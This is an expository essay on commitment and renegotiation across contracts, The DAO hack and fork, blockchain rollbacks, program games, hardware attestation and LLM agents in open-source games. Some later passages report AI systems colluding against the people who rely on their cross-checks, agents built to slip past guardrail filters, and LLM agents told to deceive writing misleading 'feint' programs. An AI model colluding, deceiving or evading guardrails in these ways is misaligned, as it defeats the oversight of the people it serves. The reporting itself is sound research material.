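They also published a short demonstration program and list what a real version would have to add. The program takes its coin toss from a timestamp, sets no deadlines and does not hold the employer's money in advance. It relies on the employer to report whether the project succeeded, so it still needs a court to punish a false report. It tosses the coin only after the employer has reported the result, whereas in the model the worker sees the toss and answers the offer before anyone knows the result.

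### Side deals and early proof

The main proof assumes that a new agreement completely replaces the old contract. Attar and colleagues show that their basic version fails if the employer can add a side deal instead. With the same numbers, the employer could promise to add 64 whenever the old contract pays 81 if the worker agrees to return 24 whenever it pays 169. The side deal would be void if the old contract paid any other amount. The worker would then not report the offer and would receive 145 in either case, which both sides prefer to the original terms.

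To prevent this, they suggest a modified contract that pays the same amount when the project fails, whatever the worker reported, so the employer cannot always infer the report from the payment. They say the modification works for a standard family of attitudes to risk, but the paper does not include the formal analysis.

The hash also gives the parties another way to cooperate. In the model, the employer's offer cannot depend on what the worker reported. But a worker who has published a hash can show the employer the random number behind it at any time. Suppose the worker publishes the hash for "no offer", shows the employer the number, and then invites an offer. The demonstration program accepts only one message, so the worker can no longer use the coin toss. The employer can safely offer 145, and the worker will accept.

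To prevent this, the worker would need to be unable to prove what the message was, even if it wanted to. Secret ballots have the same aim, because a buyer has little reason to pay for a vote that the voter cannot prove. The requirement may be harder to meet when the worker is an AI system, because an employer that runs the system may be able to read both the message and the toss in the system's records.

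Renegotiation could also be less of a problem for artificial agents in another respect. Fudenberg and Tirole's worker wants to renegotiate because he dislikes risk. A program that maximized only its average pay would not accept a lower average in exchange for certainty. The employer therefore could not save money by offering a fixed wage, and the original contract would survive without a coin toss.

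### Offers at other times, and changes to the code

The worker also needs a chance to use the private channel before answering an offer. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, bases this requirement on the law of duress, which protects people's ability to seek advice before they sign a new contract. The 2026 version relies instead on the rule that both sides must consent to a change. The employer can demand an immediate answer but cannot take away a right the old contract gives the worker.

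The employer might also try again after a refusal. Attar and colleagues extend the result to an unlimited number of offers, provided there is always some chance that the current round will be the last. They say a similar contract works if the worker makes the offers, but then the employer needs the private channel. In 2011, the cryptographers Rafael Pass and abhi shelat considered a related problem, how to design protocols (the rules by which programs exchange messages) that survive a proposal to change strategy midway.

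All of this depends on the old contract staying in force until the worker agrees to replace it. As Attar and colleagues note, many smart contracts include functions that let certain people stop them or replace their code. For example, MakerDAO, a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain, has an emergency shutdown, and upgrades to Compound, another lending system, can replace the program's logic while keeping its records. An employer with the power to make such an upgrade could delete the coin toss and then offer the fixed wage. This would be reneging, since the worker never agreed to removing the coin toss, and the contract's design doesn't protect against reneging.

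Some systems impose a delay between approving a change and carrying it out, so that users who object have time to leave. The delay also slows fixes to security flaws. Even if a contract has no functions that allow changes, the people who run the blockchain can sometimes agree to undo what it has done, as Ethereum's did with The DAO in 2016.

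## The DAO: a contract advertised as unstoppable and reversed in 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that existed only as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Wall (2016), it was advertised as "immutable, unstoppable, and irrefutable computer code", and under its terms no other document could add to or change what the code provided. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in the code to take about a third of the money. Less than five weeks later, the people who ran Ethereum took it back. The case tests whether code can bind people who can change the system it runs on.

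### How a blockchain carries out a contract

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. Ethereum's ledger records how much ether, its currency, each account holds. It also stores programs, which can hold ether too. To use a program, a person sends the network a signed message called a transaction. In 2016, computers called miners competed to add the next batch of transactions, or block. The winner ran the programs and published the results. The other computers repeated the calculations and ignored the block if their results differed. Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, who deposit ether as security, but the computers still check each other's work.

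This checking protects a contract from any single party. If a programmer rewrote one copy of the contract, its results would differ from those of all the other copies, and the network would ignore them. Rodrigues points out in *Law and the Blockchain* that programmers cannot alter code they have released unless the code allows changes or they can persuade a large and scattered community. Courts have the same difficulty. A judge can fill a gap in a paper contract, but a judgment does not change the code that thousands of computers run. It can bind only people the court can identify.

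### The flaw and the drain

The DAO opened on 30 April 2016. Investors exchanged ether for tokens that let them vote on which projects the fund would support. By the end of May they had put in more than $150 million. According to CoinDesk's *Will ETH Survive?* (2022), the sale took in just under 15% of all the ether in existence.

An investor who disagreed with the others could leave by "splitting", which moved their share into a new fund called a child DAO. The code moved the ether, then called a program that the investor controlled, and only then reduced the investor's recorded balance. The attacker's program used that call to request another split, and because the recorded balance had not yet changed, the fund paid out again. Ethereum's co-founder explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016), a notice posted during the attack, that this let the attacker collect ether many times in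 one transaction.

The DAO's developers had some warning. David Gerard's *The DAO* quotes Stephen Tual of Slock.it, the company behind the fund, announcing on 12 June that a bug of this kind put no DAO money at risk. On 17 June the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. Nobody could repair the code in time, because any change needed two weeks' consensus among the investors.

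The code also delayed the attacker, who could not withdraw ether from a new child DAO for about 27 days. On 21 June a group of volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether, most of what remained, into child DAOs of their own. BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"* explains that each side could then keep pursuing the other into new child DAOs, and that because both could automate this, the ether might never be withdrawn.

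### Freezing the money or moving it

The people who ran Ethereum had three main options. The estimates of investors' losses come from Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by computer scientists.

| Option | Who had to act | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nobody | Lose 30% to 100% |
| Freeze the attacker's ether (a "soft fork") | A majority of miners | Get back about 0.70 ether for each ether invested |
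| Move the ether to a recovery contract (a "hard fork") | Everyone who wanted to use the new version of the ledger | Get back nearly everything |

Developers tried the freeze first because it needed the least agreement. Miners would refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its children. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) explained how miners could vote on the freeze by raising or lowering the limit on computation in each block, which they already controlled. CryptoCoinsNews reported that someone claiming to represent the attacker had promised a million ether and 100 bitcoin, to be shared among miners who opposed the freeze. Nobody confirmed that the offer was genuine.

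The freeze failed because it would have let attackers flood miners with useless work without paying for it. Miners charge a fee for the computation that a transaction requires, which normally makes such an attack expensive. But a miner usually had to run a transaction to find out whether it would touch the frozen ether. Hacking Distributed pointed out on 28 June that an attacker could send transactions that performed a long calculation and touched the frozen ether only at the end. Miners would have to do the work and then discard the transaction without collecting the fee. Within hours miners began to reverse their votes, and the developers withdrew the software.

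Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) drew the general conclusion that even a majority of miners could not easily block a single contract. It called soft forks "a reneging on that agreement by a colluding group of miners" and presented the difficulty of imposing them as a benefit. But this difficulty ruled out only soft forks, and a hard fork, which is a more drastic intervention, was still possible.

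The hard fork changed Ethereum's rules to move all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract at block 1,920,000. Investors could then exchange every 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. No other transactions were affected, although some people at the time described the fork as winding back the ledger. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no single body could make the decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development. The developers of Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, let ether holders decide by vote whether the program would accept the fork by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* put support at 87%.

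The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that the fork had moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new version. Investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether.

A minority kept the old version of the ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the fork never happened and the attacker still had the ether. Buterin (2016) told users in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both ledgers.

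### The arguments for and against reversal

Much of the argument was about what investors had agreed to. In an open letter that Morris (2016) quoted in *Fortune*, someone claiming to be the attacker said they had examined the code and "rightfully claimed 3,641,694 ether". Buterin doubted the signature on the letter, but The DAO's own terms gave some support to the argument that the code was the whole agreement and that the attacker had therefore followed it.

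An essay in Vice replied that the intention behind the code should matter more than its wording. Judges sometimes depart from the wording of a law when following it would defeat the law's purpose, whereas a program applies its rules even in cases its programmers did not foresee. The essay also argued that no blockchain had removed the need for trust, since each depended on its developers and miners. It said they had a duty to act if they agreed that a transfer was wrong and no court could correct it.

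The declaration that founded Ethereum Classic opposed the reversal, arguing that once people could change the ledger for moral reasons, every transaction would be open to question. It asked who, in a global community with different laws and customs, was entitled to judge right and wrong. It also objected that one person's ether was no longer as good as another's. Patterson, in *The DAO Was Not Hacked*, stressed that The DAO was only one program running on Ethereum and thought the best response was to do nothing.

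Supporters of the fork thought the precedent would be limited. Colony, a company building on Ethereum, noted in a post that neither Buterin nor the Foundation nor any software team could force a hard fork alone, and took the fierce debate as evidence that forks would stay rare. In another post, Colony admitted that no objective test could settle when a fork was justified and said people would know such a case when they saw it, which gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to rely on a contract.

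Critics also questioned who had decided. Ethereum Classic called the vote unrepresentative and complained that its organisers had described it as unofficial until the day before they acted on it. A critic in Bitcoin Magazine accepted that the Foundation had acted in good faith, but said that the system depended on that good faith and that everyone now knew it. Wall objected that people who settle a dispute by vote may follow their own commercial interests, which is why parties to ordinary contracts usually prefer a disinterested court.

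### Why the code did not hold

As its promoters had advertised, nobody managed to change The DAO's code from inside, even to stop a theft in progress. But the code ran on a ledger, and the people who maintained the ledger could change the balances it recorded. They were not parties to the contract, though many of them had money in it.

The attacker did not consent to the change either. Wall cites a report that someone claiming to represent the attacker offered to return part of the ether if they could keep the rest. Accepting that offer would have been a renegotiation. The community refused and took all of the ether, which was closer to reneging, at least for those who regarded the attacker as a legitimate party.

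Vlad Zamfir, an Ethereum researcher, wrote in *The DAO Hard Fork, and the Negotiation that Couldn't Happen* that a negotiated return of nearly all the money would be the best result, but that after the freeze failed, only a credible prospect of a hard fork could put the community in a strong bargaining position. Suppose the attacker saw a 90% chance of a fork and expected to keep all 3.6 million ether otherwise. Holding out would then be worth 0.36 million ether on average, so the attacker should have accepted any deal that left more than that. But the community had little reason to give up even this much if it could fork. The threat of a fork, unlike the threats in Schelling's examples, needed no commitment, because most of the fork's supporters wanted to carry it out anyway.

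They had reasons besides the stolen money. Gerard reports that the price of ether fell from $21.50 to $15 after the attack. With about 80 million ether in existence, the fall cost holders about $500 million, or ten times the amount stolen. Holders could not expect a reversal to recover all of that, since part of the fall probably reflected doubts about Ethereum's software. Still, even those who had never bought a DAO token had a stake in the result. Zamfir also worried about the legal and regulatory precedents that a successful theft might set.

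The contract had been hard to change because thousands of people would have to agree on a change and adopt it together. The loss was large enough to justify that effort, and several circumstances made it easier. The 27-day delay gave people time to argue, write software and vote. The ether was still in accounts that everyone could identify, so the developers could move it without disturbing other users. Many people also ran the same program, so those with no strong opinion could adopt the change by keeping its default setting.

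### Later contracts and later reversals

Many contracts are much easier to change because someone holds an upgrade key and can replace the program's rules, as happens when Compound is upgraded. Companies that issue digital dollars have a simpler power: they can block any account that holds their tokens.

A theft of about $6.36 billion from the Binance exchange on 29 October 2026 showed how much difference this makes. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the issuers Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion of the stolen funds within 40 minutes of the main theft. Two days after the theft, the attackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which no company could freeze.

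The thieves had paid to get out of the issuers' reach. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) found that they exchanged $325 million of Tether's tokens for about $285 million of ether, a loss of more than 12%. Some of that may be the cost of selling so much in a hurry, but it gives a rough idea of what an asset that no issuer could freeze was worth to someone who expected a freeze.

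The ether they held was about 0.35% of the total supply. *Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence*, a comment by security researchers on Bentham's Gaze, estimates that the DAO's attacker took about 4%. The average holder of ether therefore had much less at stake in 2026 than in 2016, and less reason to support another fork.

Some contracts have no key. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits to hide where the money came from. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change its main contracts. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The relevant law let it block foreign "property", and the court held that contracts nobody could alter were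 not property, since nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The ruling did not extend to contracts that someone could still change, so giving up the key had legal as well as technical consequences. The people who run Ethereum could in principle still override such a contract, as they did with The DAO.

The operators of Sui, a smaller blockchain, did something similar in 2025. On 22 May an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators froze most of the rest by refusing transactions from the attacker's accounts. Only the attacker's signature could move this money, so a validator could recognise a forbidden transaction by its sender, without running it. This avoided the weakness that defeated Ethereum's freeze. Returning the money required new software that allowed a transfer without that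 signature. Validators with about 90% of the voting power approved the change within a week of the theft.

Two more networks turned to reversals in August 2026. Faridi (2026) reported in *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit* that Harmony's validators were preparing to discard part of their ledger after someone forged trillions of tokens. On 30 August an attacker borrowed $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending system on the Cronos blockchain, against a token whose price had been driven up about a hundredfold. The validators halted Cronos and restored it to its state before the attack, as Daodu (2026) describes in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*.

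The Cronos reversal was cruder than Ethereum's because it erased 10,961 blocks, or nearly two hours of everyone's transactions. It recovered about $111.2 million, but another $9.19 million had already moved to other blockchains, where Cronos's validators had no power. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum resist such rewinding because coordinating thousands of independent operators is practically impossible. The DAO fork shows that a large group can sometimes coordinate on a narrower change if it has several weeks and enough to gain.

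### If the operators were artificial agents

People made the decisions in all these cases, so applying them to artificial agents is inference. Agents that ran a ledger might be able to compare proposals, count votes and install new software in seconds. If contracts on the ledger are protected by the difficulty of coordinating a reversal, easier coordination would make them less secure, and much smaller losses could be worth reversing.

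The effect could be strongest for threats, because both parties may want to undo them. Suppose two trading programs each deposit 50 tokens in a contract that will destroy the deposits unless the programs agree on a price by noon. They miss the deadline, and both would benefit from recovering the 100 tokens. Neither has a reason to object, whereas the DAO's attacker had every reason to resist the fork. Suppose also that reversing the loss requires persuading 1,000 operators. At 0.2 tokens each, this would cost 200 tokens, more than the deposits are worth. At 0.01 tokens each, it would cost only 10, leaving 90 for the programs and the operators to share. Programs that predicted this would not take the deadline seriously. The same operators could override a contract designed to make renegotiation unprofitable, such as the one by Attar and colleagues.

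Operators would still have a reason to refuse if customers valued a ledger that nobody altered. In the example, they should turn the programs down if the reversal would lose them more than 90 tokens of business. Reversals on a public ledger are easy to see, so operators' concern for their reputation could protect the commitment. But this works only if customers object, and they may not object to a small correction that both parties wanted. Most of Ethereum's users stayed with the version that reversed the DAO theft.

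The number of operators could also overstate how hard a ledger is to change. A thousand validators that all run copies of one AI model may respond to a proposal in much the same way, so persuading one could mean persuading them all. A ledger whose operators used different models and answered to owners with different interests would be harder to change.

Easy coordination would also help agents that opposed a reversal. They could quickly set up their own version of the ledger, as Ethereum Classic's supporters did, and customers could move there. The two trading programs would then recover their deposits on one ledger and lose them on the other, so the threat would keep some force, in proportion to the value of the tokens on the unaltered ledger. Operators might also use hardware proofs of what code their machines run to show that those machines would reject such changes, but they could still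 continue the ledger on other machines.

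## Programs that read each other's code, and hardware that proves which code is running

Investors in The DAO could read its code before they handed over their money. Programs can read code too. In what game theorists call a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and choose its action based on what it finds. In theory, this allows players to cooperate even if they meet only once and have no court or reputation to rely on.

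The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect (cheat) without seeing the other's choice.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the repeated game, each player does better in the round by defecting, but here there is no later round in which to punish defection. So both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

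### Cooperating only with a copy

Suppose each player submits a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to McAfee (1984) and lists later appearances in Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could gain by submitting a different one.

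Two copies of this program are in equilibrium. Each finds a match and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If the second player submits anything else, the first player's program finds a mismatch and defects, which leaves the second player with at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The program responds to the other program's code rather than its action, so it can always get an answer by comparing the two files. Promises that respond to actions can be impossible to satisfy together. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be lower than the other.

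Tennenholtz extended the method to other games. The players settle on a plan, and each submits a program that follows the plan if all the programs match. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player's payoff as low as they can. Any plan that gives each player at least this lowest payoff can be an equilibrium, provided that players who randomise do so independently.

Kalai and colleagues removed that last restriction. In one of their games, two players each decide whether to fight for a prize. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if neither fights, each gets nothing. The best equal result is an average of 5 each, which the players get if one of them is chosen at random to fight. Programs that randomise independently will sometimes both fight or both give way, so their best equal result is an average of 3⅛ each,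 when each fights with probability 5/8.

The solution is to let the players control a lottery jointly. In a simple version, each player submits the number 1 or 2 along with its commitment. The first player gets the prize if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. A player who picks at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other player does. Kalai and colleagues proved that for any two-player game, suitable commitments can support every combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together, provided each gets at least the minimum. Either player can decline to commit and play the original game instead.

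Commitments can also take forms other than programs. For example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. It is an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers, for the same reason that submitting two copies is.

However, the copy program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one copy would make the other defect. Two companies using it would have to agree on every character, and neither could fix a bug alone.

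Later designs tolerate differences between the programs. In one design, a program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

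*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another design, which runs the other program to see what it does. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, the program cooperates without simulating in a small share of cases. If that share is one in ten, a chain between two such programs ends after about ten steps on average, and a program that always defects would get an average payoff of only 1.4 against it.

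These designs assume that each program can read the other's code in full, which is rare in practice. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could cooperate against the people relying on them.

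### Submitted once and final

All these results depend on the programs being final. Tennenholtz's programmers each give a program to a shared computer, which then runs them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), the players submit their programs simultaneously and the programs then act. Kalai and colleagues thought a full theory should be "dynamic", with commitments that gradually increase, but did not develop one.

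Reading another player's program is useful only if the same program will act. Suppose the second player can replace its program after the first player's program has read it and decided to cooperate. The second player shows the copy program, swaps in one that always defects, and gets 5 while the first player gets nothing. A first player who expects this will defect, and both will get 1.

A good chance of detection can partly make up for a commitment not being final. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) describes a model by Halpern and Pass in which players choose a strategy tentatively and can abandon it, but the other player may notice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the first player's program has probability *d* of detecting a swap in time to defect. The swap then yields 5 − 4*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if *d* is above one half.

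Cooperation survives, however, if the first player has submitted the copy program and the second player can resubmit after seeing it, provided the copy program reads the new version. The second player's best reply is then another copy.

But a first player whose program is final can demand more. It could submit a program that always defects unless the other program always cooperates, in which case it defects 60% of the time. The second player averages 1.2 by always cooperating and gets 1 by refusing, so it cooperates, and the first player averages 4.2. Being able to revise its program therefore hurts the second player. Each player would want to be the first to submit a final program, which starts a commitment race.

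While both players are cooperating, they would not both agree to change the outcome, because mutual defection is worse for both and any result that gives one of them more than 3 gives the other less. The danger at that point is that one of them will renege. Renegotiation could undo the punishment, which is that both programs defect if they do not match. When that is about to happen, both players would rather reopen the game than take 1 each.

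If a stray comment caused the mismatch, reopening gives both players 3 and does no harm. But a player could deliberately cause a mismatch and then propose a settlement worth 4.2 to itself and 1.2 to the other. If this succeeds with probability *r* and both get 1 otherwise, the player's expected payoff is 1 + 3.2*r*, which is more than 3 if *r* is above 5/8. A player who expected only an equal settlement would have no reason to cause a mismatch. DiGiovanni and colleagues design programs that from the start include a procedure for reopening.

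### Who runs the shared computer

Tennenholtz's shared computer prevents both reneging and renegotiation, as long as its operator lets no one change a program. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns against relying on a single operator. An operator who alone can see the agents' settings could take a bribe to misreport them, and no agent could prove it. The paper argues that AI agents could instead commit through blockchains and cryptography, which spread trust among many parties.

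A smart contract could hold two programs and run them against each other, and neither owner could change their program alone unless the contract allowed it. But on many blockchains, the operator who assembles the next block sees other people's transactions before they take effect. Sun and colleagues describe how operators use this early access to simulate what other agents' programs will do and insert profitable transactions of their own just before or after those agents' transactions.

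An operator that was also a player in a program game could read the other player's program before submitting its own. It could also win the joint lottery every time by waiting to see the other player's number and then choosing a number that wins. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the players submit their numbers encrypted and reveal them only once both are fixed.

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular neural network produced a particular answer, but this is difficult for large AI models. Sun and colleagues reported that it made even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems therefore watch for cheating and penalise it afterwards. This works poorly when a single act of cheating can earn far more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

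### How remote attestation works

Some hardware offers a faster way to show which program is running. Many processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program the chip has loaded there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the main steps.

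1. The chip loads the program and computes its hash, which changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program asks for a report. The chip combines the hash with any data the program supplies, such as its latest answer, and signs the result with a key that the machine's owner cannot obtain. The chip's manufacturer or the cloud company certifies this key.
3. The other party checks the signature, computes the hash of the published code, and compares it with the hash in the report.

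The report must also be recent. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, explains that an owner could save a report from the approved program, change the program and then present the old report. To prevent this, the other party sends a new random number each time, and the report has to include it.

Even a recent attestation report shows only which code was running at one moment. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) discusses malicious software that runs between checks and then erases itself. The paper's remedy, for small devices such as energy meters, is to have the hardware record when the program's memory last changed.

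Secret keys extend the protection to the program's later actions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists sealed storage among the core features of these environments. The chip can encrypt a secret so that only a program with the same hash can open it. If the owner alters the program, the new version has a different hash and cannot use the old one's keys. Two programs playing the prisoner's dilemma could therefore prevent either player from showing one program and acting with another. They would exchange reports, check that their hashes match, and accept only actions signed with the keys named in those reports.

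Jin and colleagues tested attestation on AI agents that ran behind a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's answers for unsafe or false content. Verification caught all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to a report, and all 100 changes to an answer. The agents took 34% longer on average, and the machine cost about 19 cents an hour, roughly 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent.

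The developer could keep the agent secret and publish only the guardrail. Schelling's house buyer could likewise use an attested filter that blocks any offer above $16,000. The seller could check the filter without learning what the house was worth to the buyer.

### An agent that held its own passwords

In late October 2024, Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots, tried to prove that they had given up control of an AI agent. They published the code as *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024). The agent, TEE_HEE, posted on X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum account.

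The developers of an AI agent usually know its passwords, so its followers cannot tell whether the agent or a person wrote a particular post. The developers could promise to forget the passwords, but *setting your pet rock free*, Nous Research's announcement of the experiment, points out that people cannot forget on purpose and that nobody could check whether they had.

The program therefore took over its accounts from inside a protected area on an Intel processor. The developers gave it the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one that only it held. It then changed the password on X, linked the X account to that email address, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions that the developers could have used to get back in. It also created the key to its Ethereum account inside the chip.

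Immediately after the program changed the password, the chip issued a report containing the program's hash and the name of the X account. Anyone could download the published code, compute its hash and compare it with the hash in the report. If they matched, the account was controlled by a program that would not give the developers the password.

The program was written to release the passwords after seven days, so that the developers could recover the account or hand it to another AI. Until then, they could not have posted from the account even if someone had paid them to. But a commitment with a known end date can support only deals that finish before that date. A threat to publish something on the eighth day would have had little credibility, because the developers could have cancelled the post by then.

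The chip protected control of the account but not the wording of the posts, because the language model that wrote them ran elsewhere. The program reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to AI models. The developers said they were trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Using a different model would have changed the posts without changing the hash. X could also have suspended the account.

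### What attestation leaves open

A matching hash shows that the program is the published one, but that program may let its owner give it new instructions. In the system by Jin and colleagues, the chip measures the guardrail before the developer loads the agent, so the developer can change the agent without changing the hash. Anyone relying on a report therefore has to read the code and find out who can update it. If updates need both parties' keys, neither party can renege alone, but they can still renegotiate. If nobody has an update key, renegotiation is also harder, but nobody can fix mistakes.

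The owner can also switch the machine off, as Nous Research acknowledged. This defeats a promise or threat to do something, though not a promise to keep data secret. Designers can get around this by having the punishment happen unless the program acts to stop it. For example, if a smart contract will destroy a deposit unless the program signs a release by noon, an owner who cuts the power before the program signs causes the deposit to be destroyed.

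A second agent can undo what the first has committed to. The seller may have proof that the buyer's program cannot offer more than $16,000, but the buyer can send another program with a higher limit. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* raises the related problem that an AI system might change something in its surroundings before an inspection that finds nothing wrong with the system itself. Exclusive control helps against a second agent, which could not post from TEE_HEE's account or spend money that only the first agent's key could release.

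Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the signing key and could misuse that authority to certify a false report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on the quality of the hardware's design and of the list of approved hashes, which must be up to date. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that lets programs on Intel and AMD chips check each other. The parties can therefore use chips from different manufacturers, but each must still trust the maker of the other's chip.

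In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could break the hardware's security, using attacks named WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail worked against Intel's and AMD's latest protections and also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists several recent generations of its server processors as affected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers used TDX, the technology TEE_HEE had used a year earlier, to forge a report that passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust.

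Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to withstand physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that such hardware is supposed to protect against exactly these attacks. This matters for commitments because the party with a reason to renege often owns the machine and so has physical access to it. Two parties who both wanted to escape a commitment would also have the access they needed.

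*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a full repair requires changes to the processor's hardware, but that machines in a guarded data centre are harder to attack. A party could place its program in a data centre that neither side controls. The commitment would then depend partly on the data centre refusing to let anyone tamper with the machine. Schelling's firms that hold other people's commitments similarly depend on their reputation.

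### Knowing the code without knowing what it will do

The copy program is short enough that anyone who reads it knows what it will do. A hash can identify a large neural network just as precisely, but it does not show how the network will behave. Even full access to the network may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Leskelä gives the example of a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. Researchers had mapped the connections between them but still understood little about how they produce the worm's behaviour.

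The guardrail test shows that code can be correctly identified and still work badly. One of the filters Jin and colleagues used missed 46% of the unsafe examples, but a report would still have correctly shown that the filter had run. A dishonest developer could also study the published filter and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the report as proof of safety.

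An agent's behaviour depends on more than its main program. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that users need to verify the model, any additional training, the tools it uses and the other agents it works with. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Omega that measures these components before they can influence the agent and includes the result in the agent's messages to others.

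If two agents use the same neural network, each can run its own copy to estimate what the other would do. But the estimate may be wrong if the other agent has different instructions or private information. A matching hash of the network does not rule out these differences unless the chip also measured the instructions and information.

Other systems check an agent's conduct directly. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes signed evidence of whether an agent's observed actions stayed within the limits of its assigned job. The survey also describes BlockA2A, which combines hardware reports with a blockchain record of what agents have done. BlockA2A can also withdraw agents' permissions. Such records help others punish an agent for breaking a commitment, but they cannot show that the agent will keep future commitments.

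A more reliable arrangement would put the commitment in a short program that controls the network's access to money or accounts. The network could propose any payment, but the short program would sign only those within the agreed limit. Other parties would need to understand only the short program. This works for simple rules such as a price limit, but not for a promise to negotiate in good faith. Judging whether an action keeps that promise may take a system as complex as the network.

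Leskelä suggests that the effort needed to check a complex commitment affects threats and promises differently. The other party has reason to make that effort for a promise of cooperation but not for a threat. The target of a threat may do better by refusing to check, because a threat the target doesn't believe gives the other side no advantage. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since their purpose may be obvious without much checking. They can make destructive threats credible but are often too crude for a complicated trade.

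## Language-model agents tested on making and keeping agreements

Theorists designed the programs that cooperate with their own copies, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first checked whether models understood such code by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84% of the time even after the researchers had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one.

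They then paired agents that all ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program that could read the other's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before the next stage, each agent saw its opponent's last program and could rewrite its own. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

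Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The main results are average scores, not rates of cooperation. All three types scored best against the honest agents, but the other two types exploited the honest agents only moderately. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and they alone made much use of "feints", programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. They gained no clear advantage from this.

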